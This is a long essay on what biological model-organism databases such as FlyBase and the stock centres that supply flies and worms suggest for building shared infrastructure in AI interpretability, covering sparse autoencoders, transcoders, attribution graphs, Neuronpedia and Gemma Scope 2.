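# What model-organism databases teach about building shared infrastructure for interpretability research

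## Model-organism databases, interpretability releases and the problem they share

Biologists do much of their work on a few model organisms, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the mouse and baker's yeast. Many laboratories study these species in standard strains, partly for their own sake and partly because the findings often carry over to other species, including humans. (AI-safety researchers have borrowed the term with a different meaning, an AI model that they deliberately train to have a flaw.) For the most heavily studied species, biologists maintain a model-organism database, a public record of what they know about the organism's genes, variants, traits and research materials. Professional curators read papers and data and turn the findings into checked, structured entries. FlyBase, the fruit fly database, dates from the early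 1990s and draws more than 800,000 page views a month, as Öztürk-Çolak, Marygold and colleagues report in *FlyBase* (2024).

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots. They now publish sets of internal directions extracted from a model, a short text label for each direction, and diagrams of how the directions affect one another on a given prompt. Anyone can download many of these releases, but the field has few shared conventions for them. Two groups studying the same model usually number their directions independently, describe them in free text and test them with different measures, so a third group has trouble telling whether the first two found the same thing.

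### One gene page

Geneticists have worked on the fly gene *white* since 1910, so its FlyBase entry is extensive. FlyBase's *Gene* report (2026) on *white*, in the release of June 18, 2026, opens with the gene's symbol, *w*, its identifier, FBgn0003996, and a short summary. The gene encodes a protein that transports molecules, including eye pigments. Flies in which the gene is broken survive well but have white eyes, which gave the gene its name. The page also gives the gene's exact coordinates on the X chromosome, where it occupies about 5,900 letters of DNA.

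FlyBase lists 1,030 variants, or alleles, of *white*, along with 251 artificial constructs and more than 300 larger rearrangements of the chromosome. Each allele has its own record. FlyBase's *Allele* report (2026) on *w1*, the first mutant found in this species, traces the defect to a piece of mobile DNA that inserted itself near the start of the gene. Published estimates of the insert's size differ (5,700 letters in one, 4,900 in another), and the curators have kept both.

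The alleles matter because of the traits, or phenotypes, they produce. *White-apricot* and *white-cherry* produce roughly the eye colours their names suggest. *White-blood* gives dark eyes in flies raised at 19 degrees and pale ones at 30. Some effects have little to do with colour. Males without a working copy of the gene, for example, see poorly and court differently. The page also records the normal gene's expression, meaning where and when it is active. Activity is highest in the Malpighian tubules, an insect's rough equivalent of kidneys. The page lists 31 standard terms for what the gene does, each tagged with the kind of evidence behind it. *White*'s part in memory, for instance, is tagged "inferred from mutant phenotype", while a computer prediction from the protein's sequence gets a different tag.

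At the bottom are 4,505 references and, before them, 62,469 living stocks connected with the gene that a laboratory can choose from. There are probably so many stocks because fly researchers use *white* as a tool. They put a shortened working copy of the gene into white-eyed flies along with whatever other DNA they want to add, and can then tell from the coloured eyes which flies took it up. A newcomer can start from an eye colour and find a DNA change, the paper that reported it and a strain to order.

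### The institutions around the page

*Living collections*, a history of fly stock centres, defines a stock as a living culture with stable, recognisable features that people maintain generation after generation. Stock centres keep these cultures and post them to laboratories. The largest, at Indiana University in Bloomington, holds roughly 90,000 strains, according to *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry*. Indiana University's *Drosophila Research Resources* traces the collection directly to the one that T. H. Morgan's group, which discovered *w1*, started early in the twentieth century.

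WormBase is the counterpart of FlyBase for *C. elegans* and related worms. It grew out of the database for the worm genome project and took its present name in 2000 (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024, *WormBase 2024*). WormBase (2025) published its final release on November 27, 2025. The site remains available as an archive, and new worm data now go to the Alliance of Genome Resources.

The Alliance is a consortium that several model-organism databases formed in 2016 to build common infrastructure. Its members include FlyBase, WormBase and the databases for mouse, rat, zebrafish and yeast. According to *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a history of the yeast resource, they have committed to standard data models and cross-species searches. FlyBase still publishes its own releases, although it has lost its grant from the US National Institutes of Health (FlyBase, 2025).

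The Gene Ontology supplies the standard terms on the *white* page. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary whose terms have definitions and stated relations to one another. The Gene Ontology has three branches, which describe what a gene's product does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does this, and which larger process it contributes to. An annotation links one gene product to one term and cites the evidence. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms and 1,135,364 experimentally supported annotations, which curators drew from more than 185,000 papers.

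### What interpretability researchers release

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any chosen place in the stack, known as a hook point, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. The activation presumably contains the concepts the model is using. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Hussein, Raval and colleagues, gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for which the concepts might be Shakespeare, literature and nature. A single position in the list responds to many unrelated things rather than standing for one concept. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have positions, so the concepts have to overlap.

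A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Write x for the activation. The encoder turns x into a longer list z:

z = ReLU(E x + a)

E is a table of weights with one row for each entry of z, a is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of x, written x̂:

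x̂ = D z + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ are the columns of a second table, D, and b is another list of offsets. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Each numbered unit, with its encoder row, its direction and its entry zᵢ, is a latent. Training adjusts E, a, D and b over a very large number of activations to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

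The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty. No entry of z is negative, so the penalty grows with the total activity of the latents. The researchers choose λ, and a larger value leaves fewer latents active but usually makes the reconstruction worse. They also normally fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions long and the entries of z small. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

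As a toy example of what the penalty does, suppose the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), the offsets in b are zero, and the dictionary has five latents.

| Latent | Direction | Value in z | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | none |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | none |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | none |

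The contributions add up to x exactly. On the encoding side, if latent 4's row in E is (0.6, 0.8, 0) with no offset, its value is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. The rows for latents 1, 2 and 5 must give values of zero or below, which ReLU sets to zero. Latents 1, 2 and 3 with values 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5 would also reconstruct x exactly. But those values sum to 3.3, compared with 2.5 for the two-latent solution, so the penalty favours the sparser solution. Real dictionaries are far larger. Hussein and colleagues work with one of 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models.

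Training numbers the latents but does not name them. To label latent 4, researchers collect the passages on which its value is above zero and ask a language model what the passages have in common, a procedure called automated interpretation. Suppose the answer is "Shakespeare". Researchers can also change the latent's value and observe the effect on the model's output, which is called steering. If they raise latent 4 from 2.0 to 5.0, the decoder returns (3.0, 4.0, 0.5) in place of the original activation. They put that list back into the model and see whether its output shifts towards Shakespeare.

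The label on a latent is a hypothesis about the studied model. A feature is the property of that model which the latent is supposed to capture, here something like an internal signal that the text concerns Shakespeare. The latent can fail to match the feature. Latent 4 might respond to any Elizabethan English, or respond only half the time that the signal is present. It might even reflect a pattern in the text that the model does not use. The field's vocabulary blurs the difference between latents and features. Hussein and colleagues call the whole list z "the latent", and many researchers call the individual units "features", which treats the hypothesis as proved.

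SAEs describe the model's state at one place, while transcoders describe how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but researchers train it to predict the layer's output from its input. The first term of the loss becomes ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the layer's real output and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. The step from input to output then runs through a small number of active latents, so researchers can trace influence from one layer to the next.

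An attribution graph records such a trace for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, and the candidate outputs. The number on an arrow between two latents is how much the first contributed to the second. If an earlier latent has the value 2.0 and the weight from it to a later latent is 0.3, the arrow gets 0.6. To make this arithmetic valid, researchers hold certain parts of the model fixed at the values they took on that prompt and add nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. They then prune the weak arrows, because an unpruned graph is too dense to read. For a question about who wrote *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, one might hope to see arrows running from the words of the title to a Shakespeare latent, and from there to the name in the answer. One graph on one prompt is only initial evidence for a circuit, which is a claim that a particular set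 of components carries out a particular computation.

### Cumulative and comparable

Shared infrastructure is supposed to make a field's results cumulative and comparable. Results are cumulative when a later study can start from an earlier record, and comparable when they measure the same thing on the same scale.

The *white* page is cumulative. It reproduces an entry from a 1992 catalogue of fly mutants that describes the protein's specific function as still unknown, though geneticists believed it carried pigment precursors across membranes. The current summaries name many of the molecules it carries, and later work has added a probable role in the ageing of gut stem cells. All of these findings are filed under one identifier, so researchers studying the gut did not have to establish again which gene this was or where it lay.

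Interpretability researchers also reuse existing resources. Hussein and colleagues used the existing Gemma Scope dictionary unchanged and mapped its 16,384 latents by similarity. They had a language model name the clusters and found that a large share of them concerned programming and code. What a reader can do next with the map depends on whether each point can be traced to a specific latent in a specific SAE.

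Making results comparable takes more than a good archive. Standard strains exist largely for this purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), breeders removed natural variability from laboratory organisms so that other laboratories could use and replicate results. NIH's *Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University* likewise gives the centre's main goal as providing access to genetically defined strains that standardise research. The *white* gene is an example of how standardisation can go wrong. The 2025 preprint *Mutation of the white gene in Drosophila has broad phenotypic and transcriptomic effects* notes that fly researchers use *white* mutants as a standard background for genetic manipulation, although earlier studies have linked the mutation to changes in metabolism, behaviour and stress responses. Suppose two laboratories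 measure how an added gene alters courtship, one in white-eyed flies and the other in red-eyed flies. Their results may differ because of the *white* mutation.

The toy dictionary has a similar problem, because doubling the length of latent 4's direction and halving its value leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A value of 2.0 in one group's release and 1.0 in another's can therefore describe identical behaviour, but a reader can't tell without knowing how each group scaled its directions. Likewise, a claim that an SAE needs "only 50 active latents per token" means little next to another group's figure unless both were measured at the same hook point, on similar text, with a similar reconstruction error.

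### A comparison the builders made themselves

Neuronpedia is the closest thing interpretability has to FlyBase. Its *Introduction* describes it as both a public database of features, activations, explanations and attribution graphs and a set of free tools for testing ideas about models, and dates its first version to 2024. At the launch, Johnny Lin, a software engineer, and Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, named biology and bioinformatics as an inspiration. They argued that biologists depend on extensive shared infrastructure for data on genomes, proteins and traits, and that the study of neural networks might benefit from something similar. They expected other ways of framing the project to be useful too, and planned to build tools quickly and discard them once they had served their purpose. That approach is quite different from the one taken by a database like FlyBase, which is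 in its fourth decade.

The main weakness of the analogy is that a gene exists whether or not anyone looks for it, whereas a latent is the product of a training run. *White* was on the X chromosome before Morgan's group saw a white-eyed fly, and two laboratories that sequence the same strain should get the same result. When FlyBase's curators merged the record of *enhancer of garnet*, a supposed separate gene, into *white*, they made a claim about the fly that was either right or wrong. A latent depends on the chosen hook point, body of text, dictionary size and value of λ, and a second run on the same model with the same choices can yield a partly different set. Laboratory flies are also partly artefacts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because of generations of breeding. But breeders changed an animal that already had genes, while an SAE's dictionary does not exist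 before training. If interpretability has a counterpart to the gene, it is more likely the feature, which would belong to the studied model however anyone chose to look for it. Databases such as Neuronpedia mostly store latents, and how often a latent corresponds to a feature is still an open question.

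## Choosing which models and which objects to build around

Anyone building an interpretability database like FlyBase has to choose which AI models to cover and what kind of object the records will describe. Biologists chose their model species over decades, with less foresight than one might expect.

### How a few species became standard

Fruit flies are small, breed fast and cost little to keep. In *Model Organisms* (2020), the philosophers of biology Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli list such traits, along with a small genome and easy storage, among those that help a species become a model organism. Other advantages, such as how readily the animal mutates, emerge only in the laboratory. Researchers also hope that findings will carry over to many other species, and that geneticists, physiologists and developmental biologists can all work on the same animal and combine their results.

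Geneticists call standard strains "wild type", although they were deliberately bred. Much fly research uses two of them, Canton-S and Oregon-R. Laboratories also standardise food, light and temperature, which Ankeny and Leonelli regard as the biggest source of uniformity. Citing the historian Robert Kohler's 1994 work on the fly, they describe the result as a resource that moves easily between laboratories. Each new group of users then adds mutants, protocols and data, which gives the next group a reason to pick the same species.

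Most of the evidence that findings would carry over to other species came later. In the Big Biology podcast interview *Life in the lab*, Ankeny calls the breadth of a model organism's relevance a "promissory claim", because biologists assumed that species shared many genes well before they could measure how many. The claim has largely held for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers identified the genes that control its programmed cell death and later found corresponding genes in humans. The chicken was on an early list of model organisms for the Human Genome Project but proved impractical. T. H. Morgan, whose group made the fly famous, also worked on a wide range of other animals, many of them marine.

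### What the standard species crowd out

Gallant (2025), in *Biologists should embrace Earth's biodiversity as a library of solutions*, argues that these same databases, polished protocols and networks of colleagues discourage biologists from trying a species that would suit their question better. He gives the Gila monster, a lizard that keeps its blood sugar steady through long fasts, as an example of what they might miss. Diabetes researchers who studied it found exendin-4, now a treatment for type 2 diabetes. He adds that US grant panels consist largely of people who work on the standard species, and that nearly 80% of drugs that succeed in mice fail in human trials.

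Ankeny and Leonelli are less worried. They report that publication data mostly do not support the complaint that model organisms have taken over biology, and in the podcast Ankeny calls the talk of dominance "quite overblown". Gallant gives no figures for how funding is divided between species. But publication counts can't settle the matter either, because they show which species biologists used, and his complaint is about the ones they would have used if the tools had existed.

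### Where interpretability has concentrated

Interpretability researchers also have favourites. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on what language models know about syntax, found that 30% of all results concern Google's BERT, and 58% concern BERT or one of its variants. The reviewers think this is probably because BERT was available early, performed well and suited many questions, which are similar to the reasons biologists adopted the fly.

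Work on dictionaries began with other small models, especially OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and EleutherAI's Pythia family, and has since moved to larger ones. In October 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed 40 models, 30 of them versions of Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The table covers the families for which the page also lists SAEs or transcoders. Size is in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

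| Family | Developer | Models listed | Size of listed models | Training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Google DeepMind | 18 | 270 million to 31 billion | No |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 12 | 0.8 to 32 billion | No |
| Llama | Meta | 3 | 8 to 70 billion | No |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 2 | 7 and 32 billion | Yes |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 1 | 20 billion | No |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 1 | 70 million | Yes |
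| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1 | 124 million | No |

The remaining two models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for which the page lists no dictionary, and CircuitGPT, which OpenAI trained with most of its internal connections set to zero so that its circuits would be easier to read directly. No release mentions Qwen3.6-27B either. At most 37 of the listed models therefore have dictionaries, and the number may be lower because several releases identify a model family but not the sizes they cover. The count also treats the pretrained and chat versions of a model as separate entries, so five sizes of Gemma 3 count as ten. The list is also incomplete, since Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page offers SAEs for a model that the home page omits.

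Ready-made SAEs already influence which models people study. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies model organisms in the AI-safety sense, in this case models that the researchers trained to have quirks relating to Italian food or military submarines. The researchers ran their SAE analysis only on the versions built from Gemma 3 1B, because few models have ready-made SAEs. They then left the SAEs out of their main results because the latents were too noisy on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

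The two senses of "model organism" are easy to confuse. The counterpart of the fruit fly is an ordinarily trained model such as Gemma 3, while a model with a planted flaw is more like a mouse strain bred to develop a particular disease. Models with planted flaws need extra documentation because, according to the full title of *The Model Organism Lottery*, how interpretable they are depends strongly on the training method. A record that lists only "Gemma 3 1B with the Italian food quirk" therefore doesn't identify the model well enough for another group to compare results.

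### What a reference model needs

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have not agreed on a model to play the role that *Drosophila* plays in biology. The survey's ideal model would be open, cheap to study and representative of other models, with public training data and several versions trained from different random starting points (seeds). None of the models listed in the survey does well on all of these criteria.

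A shared model needs at least open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, so that outsiders can rerun a study and extend it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reran an earlier study of how GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B handle facts and counterfactuals, and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was also public, but it was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes to run. Both studies used the software library TransformerLens, which loads the original weights unaltered.

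Public training data would let a researcher investigate why a feature exists. If a latent responds to Shakespeare, for example, the researcher could check how often Shakespeare appeared in the training data and what text appeared alongside it. Among the families in the table, only OLMo and Pythia allow this. Researchers also need models trained from multiple seeds to tell a general property of such models from an accident of one training run. Copying a file gives every laboratory an identical model, a degree of standardisation that fly breeders can't reach, but the copies all come from the same run.

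A model's size limits who can study it. In *Under the hood of a reasoning model*, the company Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek's R1 and acknowledged that most independent researchers would struggle to run a model that large. It therefore also uploaded databases of the text that most activated each latent. Readers can browse these, but testing a latent on a new sentence still requires running R1.

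Models that resemble the most capable systems tend to have shorter expected lifetimes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is probably the model on Neuronpedia's list closest to the frontier. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that an updated version overtook the company's larger flagship on independent tests. The July 2026 update kept the architecture but replaced the weights. A dictionary for the earlier preview would still fit into the new version, but researchers could not assume that its latents responded to the same things. GPT-2 small's weights, by contrast, have stayed the same since 2019, but the model can do very little of what makes current models worth worrying about.

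On these criteria, OLMo 3 7B is arguably the best single choice. It has open weights and public training data, a modest laboratory can run it, and at least one SAE exists for it. Gemma has far more dictionaries and presumably more users, but Gallant thinks this same advantage keeps biologists working on the wrong species. Covering one model from each family would take more resources but reduce the risk of building around the wrong model. General-purpose tools would also help, and Gallant wants similar platforms in biology that work for any species. In January 2026, Neuronpedia reported that circuit-tracer, a library for making attribution graphs, is no longer limited to selected models, though someone still has to supply the transcoders.

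### Closed models

None of the 40 models is closed, but developers such as Anthropic publish interpretability findings about models whose weights they keep private. Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs, for example, was largely about Claude 3.5 Haiku. An outsider can read the graphs but can't run the model on a prompt the developer didn't choose, train a second SAE to see whether the same latents reappear, or change a latent and check the reported effect. An outsider also can't find out how many prompts gave unreadable graphs unless the developer reports it.

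Repeating the method on an open model is a partial substitute. Neuronpedia lets anyone generate attribution graphs, and the example on its home page, a prompt about Dallas, uses Gemma 2 2B. A good result there is evidence that the method works, but only weak evidence for a particular claim about Claude, which may do the same task differently. Developers could let outsiders test such claims more directly without releasing weights, by running their prompts and returning the activations, but outsiders would have to trust that the activations came from the model in question.

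This probably rules out closed models as reference models for shared infrastructure. A database could still record claims about them and clearly mark that nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the work.

### The case for waiting

Once the models are chosen, the next question is what to describe in them. Latents are the obvious unit because most releases contain them, but they may be poor guides to features. If so, creating identifiers, labels and matching rules for latents would commit the field to the wrong unit.

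In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test that supports this worry. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. An SAE learns its directions without labels. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to pick up the essential concept and ignore accidental patterns, and so to cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

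The experiments used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. A further 3,850 prompts from other datasets tested generalisation. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests with alarming contents, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-looking text in capitals. The score was the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

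The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so that the choice of latents would not affect the comparison. That probe scored 0.048 lower than the original on unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAE. The first of these scores, about 0.95, means that the probe puts about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with one in a thousand for the original probe. The SAE had evidently discarded some of the relevant information.

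This was one concept in one model, and Smith and colleagues caution that harmful intent may be too fuzzy to reduce to a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have failed. The SAEs were useful for cleaning the data. One latent that separated the two classes well seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Removing such clues probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

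*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. SAEs may do better on real models. Even so, the result matters for databases, because a released SAE can have a respectable reconstruction score while most of its latents match no particular feature.

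Smith and colleagues said they were lowering the priority of basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2 anyway, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeats that it has deprioritised the basic research and hopes the release will be useful to others. The two decisions are compatible, because an imperfect tool can be worth distributing, but they mean that one of the main suppliers of dictionaries doesn't expect them to be the field's permanent unit.

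By November 2026, Neuronpedia offered several methods besides SAEs. It had a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. It also had an "assistant axis", a direction for tracking whether a chatbot is drifting from its usual character, and the Jacobian lens, which shows concepts that a model represents at each token. According to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, researchers have to fit the lens separately to each model. A database with records only for latents would have no place for most of this.

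### Standardising what outlasts a method

One reply is to standardise what any method needs (models, locations, prompts and kinds of evidence) and leave the method open. The history of genetics gives this approach some support. Geneticists named and mapped the gene *white* decades before anyone knew genes were made of DNA. Their records stayed useful after that discovery because they referred to strains other people could breed and eye colours they could see.

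A weights file doesn't mutate, so a result about a particular version of Gemma 3 will remain checkable for as long as someone keeps the file and software that can run it. The result is less certain to stay relevant. Fly research is partly meant to help explain the human body, which hardly changes in a century, but AI developers replace their best models within months. The list of reference models will therefore need regular additions, and old entries will matter mainly as history.

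Locations work fairly well as objects to build around, because a location's name is permanent within one model, but the names are only approximate across models because architectures keep changing. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes software with 34 standard hook points that cover models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Most language models pass one running list of numbers from layer to layer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four parallel streams, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (EasyDeL)*, which describes a converted version of the model. Its successor divides its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder and adds a separate memory for short sequences of tokens, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Lin's software can handle several streams, so its scheme can be extended, but "after layer 20" in the new model may have no real equivalent in the old one.

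Prompts are easy to store but harder to reuse. Models split text into tokens differently, so a finding about the fifth token of a sentence in one model may not transfer to another. DeepMind's test set also drew partly on internal chat data that outsiders don't have. A simple probe already scores 0.999 on that set, so a new method can score clearly worse but hardly any better.

Kinds of evidence are the best candidates. "The researchers changed this and the output changed as predicted" means much the same whether "this" is a latent, an attention head or a direction found by a linear probe. But evidence has to be attached to something, and leaving the method open also leaves open what takes the place of the gene, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Neuronpedia deals with this by accepting several kinds of object, including probes, latents and custom vectors. Many of them can share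 one format, a direction at a named location in an exact version of a model, but the text from a natural language autoencoder can't.

The reply therefore justifies building an archive now, in which anyone can find a result and repeat it, but not yet a page like the one for *white*, which gathers a century of findings under a single identifier. Such a page would require a way to tell when a latent, a probe and a sentence of text refer to the same feature. Until one exists, builders would be wise to make latents a record type they can retire without rebuilding the rest of the archive.

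## Depositing and distributing what others will reuse

A fly or worm researcher who needs an existing mutant can usually order it from a stock centre, such as the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center or, for *C. elegans*, the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center (CGC) at the University of Minnesota. Interpretability researchers instead download dictionaries from file-hosting sites. Copying these files costs almost nothing, but nobody does most of the work that a stock centre's staff do.

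### Accepting and cataloguing a strain

Bloomington can't take everything that researchers offer. A genetic screen, in which researchers create mutations in many flies and search the descendants for interesting effects, can produce around 150,000 new strains. Funders typically pay for a screen only if other laboratories will be able to use the flies, but most laboratories can't maintain that many. According to *Living collections*, Bloomington's managers have become cautious about accepting uncharacterised strains whose use is unclear.

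The CGC aims to hold, for every worm gene, a strain with a completely disabled copy of that gene, along with useful genetic tools, according to NIH's *Caenorhabditis Genetics Center*. *Large-Scale Screening for Targeted Knockouts in the Caenorhabditis elegans Genome* describes two laboratories that produced mutants in bulk and had to stabilise them before the CGC would accept them. A worm with a mutation on only one of its two chromosome copies will have some offspring without it. The laboratories therefore bred worms with the mutation on both copies or, where that would kill the animal, paired the mutant chromosome with one that keeps the mutation in the population.

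Most mutant flies look alike, so a poorly labelled vial is useless. Bloomington's managers agree on names with FlyBase's curators, sometimes before the paper describing the strain is published. NIH lists what goes into each catalogue entry, including the strain's origin, the genes involved and possible uses. WormBase regularly imported the CGC's records, including more than 1,500 in one release.

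In the mid-1990s, a panel of geneticists praised the excellent condition of the flies at the Mid-America Stock Center in Ohio, but found that the centre kept too many old strains of little use to current research and that its stock lists did not follow FlyBase's naming rules. The centre lost its federal funding and closed in 1997. *Living collections* treats the outdated collection and poor documentation as important reasons for this.

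### Keeping it alive and checking it

Nobody has found a reliable routine method for freezing flies, so Bloomington's staff move every culture to fresh food about every two weeks. When *Living collections* appeared in 2019, about 55 mostly part-time stock keepers maintained some 300,000 cultures. They kept each strain in at least two vials, with a backup elsewhere in the building.

Worms are easier to maintain because they survive freezing. Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues (2025) report in *From nematode to Nobel* that stocks frozen in liquid nitrogen for over 40 years are still viable. The CGC stores samples in two buildings and a complete copy of the collection in Colorado. Freezing is probably the main reason it manages with four full-time and two part-time staff, although its collection is also less than a third the size of Bloomington's.

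At Bloomington, three or four scientists with doctoral training investigate when a customer suspects that a strain does not match its label. They cross the flies with known strains and check whether the offspring inherit the expected traits, which can take several weeks. If the strain has broken down, they replace it from the backup or try to rebuild it, but occasionally they lose it altogether.

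Staff at the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center (CGC) check each strain under a microscope before sending it, but only for visible traits, according to the *CGC FAQ*. They do no molecular analysis. The centre warns in its *Conditions of Use* that the listed genotypes come from donors and that it can't guarantee them. It relies on users to report mistakes.

About once a year, Bloomington also publishes a list of obsolete, redundant or little-used stocks that it proposes to discard. The June 2017 list had 1,192 entries. Researchers can object, or order a stock and keep it themselves. The managers look at how many papers a strain has led to and consult donors and users, but some donors are reluctant to see years of their work destroyed.

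### Sending out the same strain

The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center now serves more than 7,800 researchers, according to NIH. The latest detailed shipping figures are older. The center (2018) reported sending 4,500 stocks a week, or about 234,000 a year, and supplying laboratories in 66 countries in 2017. Oliveira, Anhezini and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting life sciences research in Brazil*, found that the center's annual distribution had levelled off by 2019, although its collection was still growing.

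The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center (CGC) holds more than 27,000 worm strains and fills about 30,000 requests a year. Robert Horvitz's laboratory has contributed 917 strains, which other researchers have requested more than 40,830 times. Without the CGC, his staff would have had to handle those requests themselves, about 45 for each strain. More than 4,100 laboratories have ordered from the CGC in the past ten years, but only about 1,600 of them have the official codes that worm laboratories use to name strains. Many of the others mainly study different organisms and want to test a gene in worms without first learning to make the mutant.

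Two laboratories that order the same strain get descendants of the same stock. If their results differ, they can largely rule out genetic background, which was the problem with the *white* mutation, and check food, temperature or how they took their measurements. Ambros and colleagues give this as one benefit of ordering disease models from the CGC.

The animals don't stay identical for long, because each population keeps acquiring mutations. In *Inhibiting ribosomal RNA synthesis in C. elegans protects against reductive stress*, a 2026 study that used several CGC strains, the researchers thawed fresh worms every three to four months as a precaution. They also crossed the CGC's strain VC1715 four times with the standard wild type, a common way to remove stray mutations, and renamed the result MGH887. The new name lets readers distinguish the altered worms from those the CGC supplied.

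Distance is a bigger problem for live animals than for data. Oliveira and colleagues report that flies sent to Brazil by standard post often take 30 to 60 days to arrive, but the packaging supports them for about two weeks, and many arrive dead. Including import paperwork, the process traditionally takes at least three months.

### Gemma Scope 2 as a deposit

On December 19, 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools for the ten Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company said that, to its knowledge, this was the largest open release of such tools by an AI lab (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

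The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, describes SAEs at three hook points in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer.

At each of the three hook points in a layer, the team trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, each at two levels of sparsity, for a total of 12 SAEs per layer. They also trained eight transcoders per layer. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have 188 layers in total, so if Google released every combination in the paper, the part of the collection that covers every layer contains 3,760 SAEs and transcoders for the pretrained models and the same number for the chat versions. For four layers of each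 model, the team covered a finer range of sizes and sparsity levels, with up to a million latents in the residual-stream SAEs.

Half of the transcoders have an extra route from input to output, called a skip connection:

ŷ = D z + b + S x

S is another learned table of weights. It computes whatever part of the MLP's work is linear, so the latents can account for the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that this improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity.

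Some of the dictionaries are cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A model with L layers therefore needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder tables, one for each pair of layers. That is 351 for the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B and 1,953 for the 62-layer 27B model, compared with 26 and 62 for ordinary transcoders. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

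Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce the collection. Most of the data was presumably activations, which users don't need to download. A trillion parameters at four bytes each take up about four terabytes, or roughly one part in 27,000 of the data stored. Some individual files are still large. Each latent in a residual-stream SAE for the 27B model needs 5,376 numbers in the encoder and as many in the decoder, so a million-latent SAE has about 11 billion parameters.

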